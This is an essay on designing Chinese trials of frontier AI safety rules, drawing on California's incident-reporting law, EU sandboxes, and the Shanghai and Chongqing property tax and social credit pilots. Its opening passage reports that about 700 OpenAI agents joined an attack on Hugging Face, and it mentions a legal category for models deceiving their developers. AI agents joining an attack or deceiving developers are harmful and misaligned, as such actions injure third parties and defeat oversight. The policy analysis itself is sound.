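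The most useful evidence so far has come from an incident the law did not cover. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but a state official told the legislature that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to Arnold and Llerena, this is because three of the law's four types of incident require actual harm, such as an injury, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The fourth type also excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

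A count of reported incidents under California's law would have missed the Hugging Face attack, one of the year's most serious AI incidents. The public learned about it from Hugging Face and OpenAI, not from the state. A Chinese city could easily avoid this mistake by testing its definition of a reportable incident on past cases before the trial begins. The definition is too narrow if it excludes the Hugging Face attack, the hijacked German website or any of Anthropic's three cases.

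There is little other evidence. The state will not start publishing anonymised summaries of incidents until 2027, and the law, as published on CounselStack, requires officials to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. In August the chair of the legislature's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying.

Outsiders can check companies against their published safety plans, but the plans can be hard to apply. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (February 2026) reported that an advocacy group had accused OpenAI of not following its plan and then calling the criteria ambiguous. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intentions" rather than verified compliance.

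California also has no useful comparison group. Most leading American developers are based there, and the laws in New York and Illinois cover many of the same companies. So even with good records of incidents, researchers could not tell how many the law had prevented.

California has nevertheless drawn lessons from the year. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, recommends safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, broader incident reporting and a power to order shutdowns. These are only proposals. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California's recent laws on AI auditors do not require any developer to have an audit.

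### What Europe's sandboxes are built to learn

The European Union's AI Act set August 2026 as the deadline for each member state to have at least one AI sandbox. Companies join voluntarily, agree a plan with a regulator and work on a product for a limited time before it reaches the market. The regulator learns how the law applies to new products, and those lessons can inform standards and later rules.

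*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto et al., 2025) divides the sandbox process into 29 activities, from advice before entry to monitoring afterwards. Some companies may want only legal guidance, while others may also have their systems tested for accuracy, bias or security. An exit report records the results and can serve as evidence in a later audit.

A Chinese trial could borrow the exit report, but the sandboxes are a poor model for the rest of the trial. They test products against an existing law, so they can't show whether the law itself prevents harm. Ahern also notes that there is little research on whether sandboxes work, even in finance, where regulators have used them since 2016. Some studies link them to more investment in financial start-ups, but that doesn't measure safety.

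### Designs for a small number of developers

The central government could run a better trial than any one city, because a city can't decide which developers elsewhere stay outside the rule. With a suitable legal basis, the CAC could choose eight developers across all four cities and draw lots to decide who comes under the rule first. The trial would then not rely on volunteers, who may be more careful than other developers. Companies would also have little reason to move, because moving would not change their place in the trial.

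If four of eight developers were under the rule, a trial could reliably detect only a large effect. Researchers could rank all eight by a score such as the share of staged incidents they reported on time. Four companies can occupy 70 different sets of places in that ranking, and each set would be equally likely if the rule had no effect. The result would be significant at the 5% level only if the companies under the rule took the top four places, or the first, second, third and fifth (2 ÷ 70 = 2.9%).

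Pairing similar companies before drawing lots is common in trials, but here it would make the 5% test impossible to pass. If the CAC paired companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI and drew lots within each pair, the groups would be more alike, but there would be only 16 possible draws. Even if the company under the rule did better in every pair, the probability of that result by chance would be 1 in 16, or 6.3%.

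The rule could also take effect at different times for different developers. Evaluators would first measure all eight developers for six months without the rule, which would then take effect for two more, chosen at random, every six months. Evaluators could compare each developer before and after its start date, and use those still waiting to estimate how much had changed for other reasons, such as more capable models. Every developer would eventually have to follow the rule, which makes the arrangement fairer. However, developers with later start dates could prepare early, which would make the rule's effect look smaller.

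If the trial had to stay in one region, Beijing would be the best choice. Its municipal legislature could phase in a rule for ByteDance, Baidu, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which share a city government and a labour market. Four companies are too few for a statistical test, but the trial could show whether the procedure worked at both large and small developers. Testing the same rule in several cities would show more, because a result that appeared only in Beijing might depend on Beijing's officials. The cities would need to use identical tests and definitions.

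Evaluators should come from outside the cities and the companies, and have the same access to every developer, including those not yet under the rule. If they found that a model from the comparison group could help someone make a biological weapon, they would have to warn its developer and the regulator at once. The warning would reduce the difference between the groups, but preventing the release of a dangerous model matters more than preserving the comparison.

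The regulator should also publish its criteria for success and failure before the first results arrive. For a testing rule, it might commit to recommending national adoption only if independent repeats of the tests matched at least 90% of developers' results and the typical delay stayed below 30 days. If repeats matched only 60% of the results, for instance, the tests would be too unreliable to use in deciding whether a company may release a model, and the regulator would have to fix them before extending the rule.

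## How a trial rule becomes hard to change

A regulator can publish its criteria for success before a trial and still find the rule difficult to drop when the results arrive. Lock-in is a state in which a trial rule is hard to change or drop, whatever the evidence says. It can take three forms:

- **A weak rule spreads:** the government extends the rule nationwide even though the trial exposed serious faults in it.
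- **A trial never ends:** the local rule stays in force for years, and nobody decides whether the whole country should have it.
- **Local versions harden:** regions build different systems under one policy, and each becomes costly to merge with the others.

These problems need different remedies, because a deadline can end a trial that has continued for years without a decision, but it can also push officials into adopting a weak rule.

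### Who gains from keeping a rule

Suppose Shanghai requires developers to test their models for biological weapons risks with a fixed set of exam questions. After two years, evaluators find that the scores don't predict whether a model could help a beginner make a harmful biological agent. The city should replace the test, but several groups would have reasons to keep it.

Developers would have hired staff and written software for this test, and a new test would mean paying again. The money already spent can't be recovered, so it shouldn't affect whether the test is changed. A developer that passes easily may also prefer the familiar test to a harder one, especially if new competitors have to pay for the familiar test too. If the city subsidised the testing, the laboratories that received the money would want the subsidy to continue.

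To change the rule, officials who had called the trial a success would have to admit a mistake. Wang and Yang found that leaders of successful pilots won promotion more often. A new testing centre would also have a director, a budget and employees whose jobs depended on the rule. Other cities might already have copied the test because it was the only published standard. The ethics review pilot ran this risk by asking for more than five standards during the same six months in which cities were trying out the reviews.

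Most of these pressures help a weak rule spread, since companies that work in several provinces would rather take one familiar test everywhere. Once a weak rule is national, it can remain in place after its faults have been publicly proven. The carbon market's tiny fines for false reports stayed in force until 2024, two years after the environment ministry exposed the forged coal tests.

### The property tax trials of Shanghai and Chongqing

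China's property tax has applied to business premises since 1986, but not to homes people live in. On 28 January 2011, Shanghai and Chongqing began to tax some homes as well. The table compares the two designs using the Shanghai government's *上海市开展对部分个人住房征收房产税试点的暂行办法* (2011), the Chongqing government's amended trial rules (2024) and a study of the Chongqing trial by Ye and Chen (2014), *重庆房产税试点改革的实效分析*.

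| | Shanghai | Chongqing |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Whole city | Nine central districts |
| Homes taxed in 2011 | Newly bought second and later homes of local families, and most homes newly bought by families from elsewhere | All detached villas, newly bought luxury homes, and second and later homes newly bought by people with no registration, business or job in the city |
| Yearly rate in 2011 | 0.4% or 0.6% of 70% of the price | 0.5%, 1% or 1.2% of the full price |
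| Tax-free area in 2011 | 60 square metres per person for local families | 100 square metres per family for a new home, 180 for an existing villa |
| Use of the revenue | Mainly affordable housing | Public rental housing |

Both taxes were mild. In an example from 环球网 (2026), a local family of three in Shanghai owns a flat of 100 square metres and buys another for 9 million yuan. The family pays tax on only 20 square metres. The bill is 5,040 yuan a year, less than 0.06% of the new flat's price.

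The trials therefore raised little money. Chongqing collected about 100 million yuan in 2011 and 140 million in 2012, according to Ye and Chen, well under 1% of the city's revenue. They also give a figure of 9.25 billion yuan for Shanghai in 2012, but this appears to cover all of the city's property tax, including tax on business premises, not just the trial.

In 2011 Jia Kang, who headed the finance ministry's research institute, said the property tax trial's effect on home prices would be carefully evaluated at the end of that year, before any extension to other cities, according to SHINE's *Real estate tax may land in more cities*. Ye and Chen cite no such evaluation in their study two years later. The clause headed "evaluation mechanism" in Shanghai's 2011 rules is about valuing homes, not judging the trial.

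Academic estimates of the tax's effect on prices differed. Bai, Li and Ouyang (2014), in *Property taxes and home prices*, used prices elsewhere in China to estimate what prices in the two cities would have been without the tax. They found that the tax lowered average prices in Shanghai by 11% to 15% and raised them in Chongqing by 10% to 12%, perhaps because buyers there switched from luxury homes to cheaper ones. Du and Zhang (2015), in *Home-purchase restriction, property tax and housing price in China*, changed how the method chose comparison cities and found no significant effect in Shanghai and a 2.52% reduction in Chongqing's annual price growth.

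With only two trial cities, the answer depended heavily on which other cities the researchers compared them with. The trials could continue for another decade without settling the question, because extra years don't add trial cities. A trial of an AI rule in one or two cities would have the same weakness.

### Fifteen years without a national decision

The central government twice planned to extend the trials. In May 2013 the State Council said it would add more places, and by July Beijing, Nanjing, Qingdao and Shenzhen had submitted plans, Ye and Chen report. That November the Party leadership instead called for faster work on a national property tax law, but no law followed.

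On 23 October 2021 the NPC Standing Committee authorised the State Council to run a wider property tax trial in places it chose. Five months later the finance ministry said conditions were not right for adding cities that year, according to Xinhua's *China will not pilot property tax reform in more cities in 2022* (2022). Caixin's *China Puts Property Tax Pilot Expansion on Hold to Ease Market Jitters* (2022) explains that an extension could have hurt local housing markets and made it harder for developers to raise cash.

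网易's *房产税半年收入2782亿，为地方税第一大税种* (2026) reports that the wider trial had still not begun in July 2026. Under the 2021 decision, the authorisation lasts five years, starting only when the State Council issues detailed rules for the trial. The State Council has not issued them, so it has no deadline for reporting back. The 网易 article instead reports that the authorisation would reach its five-year limit in October 2026. That month, the magazine Caijing wrote that officials had not announced whether they would use the authorisation or shelve it.

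Meanwhile, the original trials continue. On 26 January 2026, Shanghai's finance, tax and housing authorities extended their detailed rules to 27 January 2031, 20 years after the trial began. The only explanation in their notice is that an evaluation (*pinggu*) had taken place, with no findings included.

The trials stayed unresolved largely because no moment suited everyone. While prices were rising, local governments earned large sums from selling land and had little reason to want the tax. Zhang Xuebo (2018), a legal scholar at the Central Party School, argues in *中国房产税改革立法的历史考察* that local governments generally resisted the tax out of short-term interest, so local trials could never have led to a national one. By 2025 land revenue had fallen to half its 2021 level, so local governments needed another source of income, but the weak housing market made a new tax on homes risky. Jia told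 Caijing that many families had also put their savings into a home and strongly opposed paying tax on it.

A frontier AI rule would directly affect about ten companies instead of millions of households, so a national decision should be politically easier. But those companies are well organised, and timing could be a similar problem. A strict rule may look unnecessary while models seem safe, and the government may be too hurried after a serious incident to consult the trial's results.

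### Social credit and the cost of local variety

Social credit is a loose set of Chinese schemes that record whether people and companies meet legal and financial obligations, and reward or penalize them accordingly. The State Council set out a national plan for 2014 to 2020, but local governments had wide freedom in carrying it out. The first official round of local pilots began in August 2015.

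The results varied widely. *Central Planning Local Experiments*, a report by the German China research institute MERICS, describes how Rongcheng gave residents individual scores, deducting points for littering and adding them for caring for elderly parents. Zhengzhou changed the dial tone on the phones of people who ignored court orders to pay debts, so that callers heard a shaming announcement. Luzhou focused on whether its liquor producers followed regulations.

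Some variety is useful in a trial, but these schemes measured different things and attached different penalties to them, so comparing their results would have revealed little. The US-China Business Council's *The Year in Social Credit* reports that national policy also encouraged provinces and cities to create their own blacklists. Even the two main national platforms shared data poorly. Each additional local list gave officials another system to maintain and made a common system harder to build.

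By 2019 critics were complaining that local authorities had applied social credit too broadly, and that some might have broken rules on collecting personal data (Caixin, *Social Credit Scores as an ‘Everything Bucket’*, 2019). In late 2020, more than five years after the first pilots, a central policy document called for control over the number of blacklists (Oxford Analytica, *China will reform social credit for tighter discipline*). Creemers (2020), a specialist in Chinese digital policy, expected a national law to end the excesses of local schemes and limit blacklists to serious offences. In January 2021 the Party's Central Committee included social credit in its plan for a "rule of law society" up to 2025 (MERICS, *China’s Social Credit System in 2021*).

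The central government could therefore rein in local schemes, but doing so took years and several documents. The work continued into 2025, when the central Party and State Council offices issued new opinions on improving the system.

AI testing could diverge in a similar way. If Shenzhen defined a dangerous model by its score on an exam and Beijing by how often it helped untrained volunteers, a developer might pass in one city and fail in the other. Regulators could not pool the results, and each city would have trained its staff and built its records around its own test. The CAC could prevent this by fixing the definitions and the record format before the trials began, while letting cities vary who did the testing or how long a release had to wait.

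### Trial rules do change

A trial rule is far from certain to become hard to change. Nearly half of the national pilots that Wang and Yang studied never became national policies. Some trials also reach a clear end, as China's resource tax reform did when it spread nationwide after starting in Xinjiang and other less developed regions, according to Caijing.

Even the property tax trials changed in detail. In January 2017 Chongqing extended the tax to the first ordinary home bought by people with no registration, business or job in the city. By 2024 the rule covered only their second and later homes again. In January 2024 the city replaced its three rates with a flat 0.5%, applied the tax to 70% of the price and raised the tax-free area for new luxury homes to 180 square metres. Shanghai widened its exemptions in 2025 for residents from elsewhere and in 2026 for adult children buying their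 only home.

These changes were quick. Chongqing's government approved the 2024 amendment at a meeting on 8 January, published it on 21 January and applied the new terms from the start of the year. Legislators took about ten months to revise the national drug law after receiving the draft. A binding AI duty would probably need a regulation from a local legislature. Such regulations are slower to change than a city government's own rules, but Shanghai has passed some for Pudong in two to three months.

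Officials could easily change the rates and exemptions, but nobody ended the trial or made the tax national. Most of the recent changes reduced the tax. A city could similarly keep a frontier AI rule but add exemptions until it covered few models.

### What waiting costs

A government worried about lock-in might wait for a trial to finish before acting nationally, but developers would release many new models in the meantime. Suppose ten developers each release a major model every six months. They would release 60 models during a two-year trial and a further year of drafting. If the trial covered four of the developers, 36 of those models would come from companies outside it.

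A tested rule would have to prevent a larger share of incidents than an untested one to make up for starting later. Suppose a provisional national rule would prevent 40% of serious incidents from the start, while a rule improved by a trial would begin two years later. Over five years, the tested rule would have to prevent about 67% of incidents once in force to match the provisional rule (40% × 5 ÷ 3). Over ten years, it would have to prevent only 50% (40% × 10 ÷ 8).

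Waiting therefore makes more sense for rules that will stay useful for a long time. The calculation leaves out incidents that the trial prevents and the harm from imposing a bad rule on every developer. It also assumes that the government never improves the provisional rule. If it did so after a year, the tested rule would take even longer to make up for the delay.

A tested rule may also be out of date by the time it becomes national. Chen Jidong (2026) raises this concern in the title of an article on AI legislation, *制定即消亡?* ("Enactment, Then Obsolescence?"). A threshold of 10²⁵ training calculations might cover every dangerous model when a trial begins but miss some three years later, as training methods improve. Test questions also stop being useful once every leading model can answer them or they have leaked into training data.

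Other parts of a rule last longer. A requirement to report every test result, including failures, would make sense for almost any future model. So would the principle that a developer should not choose its own checker. A trial that mainly set a pass mark could be worthless before it finished, but a trial of these procedures could still be useful in three years, even if its tests were obsolete.

### Expiry dates and required decisions

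The property tax cases suggest that a trial period should begin on a fixed calendar date, so that an agency can't postpone the expiry date by delaying its detailed rules. They also suggest that any extension should come with a published evaluation, which Shanghai's 2026 extension lacked.

The main drawback of an expiry date is that it leaves less time to learn from the trial. If the report is due six months before expiry, as in the 2021 property tax decision, it can cover only the first 18 months of a two-year trial. Developers may also put off hiring safety staff if they expect the rule to lapse.

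Requiring a named body to decide whether to adopt, change or end a trial rule reduces the risk that a safety duty lapses before officials agree on a replacement. In the drug licensing trial, the government seems to have largely decided what to do before the deadline. For an AI trial, the legislature could require the evaluators to publish their findings at least three months before the vote, and keep the duty in force for up to six months if the vote came late.

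Officials who are forced to decide on thin evidence may adopt a weak rule because ending it would look like failure or because they have no alternative ready. In 2016 the central government raised the local share of value-added tax from 25% to 50%, at first for two to three years. When the period ended there was no replacement, Jia told Caijing, and the 50% share is still in force. A regulator should therefore have someone draft a replacement for an AI rule during the trial. The draft takes extra work and may never be used, but without one the existing rule has an advantage just because it exists.

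### Thresholds that move

Shanghai's property tax has a price limit that updates automatically each year. The lower rate of 0.4% applies to homes that cost no more than twice the previous year's average price for new homes. The average in 2025 was 46,268 yuan per square metre, so the limit for 2026 became 92,536 yuan without the city having to debate a new figure. This was the limit's first fall since 2018.

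An AI rule could use a similar formula, for instance by covering every model that scores at least 90% as well as China's best model on a published set of tests. The threshold would rise as models improved. But companies would find it harder to know in advance whether the rule applied to them, and some might deliberately score just below the threshold. The rule could also stop covering older models that were still dangerous, such as one that could help someone make a biological weapon.

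The rule would therefore also need a fixed danger level, which a regulator would have to set by judgement. A regulator that can update this level quickly can also weaken it quickly. It could be allowed to tighten the level at short notice but required to publish evidence and get an outside opinion before loosening it. An overly strict level would then take longer to correct, which would burden developers.

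### A temporary national minimum

The central government could also set modest national requirements while a few regions tried stricter ones. For example, every frontier developer might have to report serious incidents and test for dangerous capabilities before release. The city of Beijing could then also require independent repeats of the tests, and Shanghai could require a 30-day wait before developers release open weights.

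This would make waiting much less harmful, because every developer would have a rule to follow during the trials. It would also limit how much local systems could come to differ. Zhang recommends a similar division for the property tax, with a central law that leaves provinces some choice over rates and exemptions. The draft law on local surtaxes that the finance ministry published in August 2026 follows this pattern, letting each province choose a rate between 11% and 13%.

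Regions might not use such freedom to set stricter rules. The credit rating agency Fitch told Caijing that provinces would have to weigh extra revenue from the surtax against staying competitive. Cities that want AI companies would face the same choice, and most would probably stay at the minimum unless the central government paid for the additional tests. Researchers would also be unable to compare the basic duty with no duty at all, so they could measure only the effects of the local additions.

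A national minimum needs a legal basis and could also become hard to change, because more companies and agencies would depend on it than on any local trial. It would need its own expiry date and required decision, because calling it temporary is not enough. The regulations that have exempted people's homes from property tax since 1986 are officially "provisional", and the NPC Standing Committee still relied on them when it authorised the wider property tax trial in 2021.
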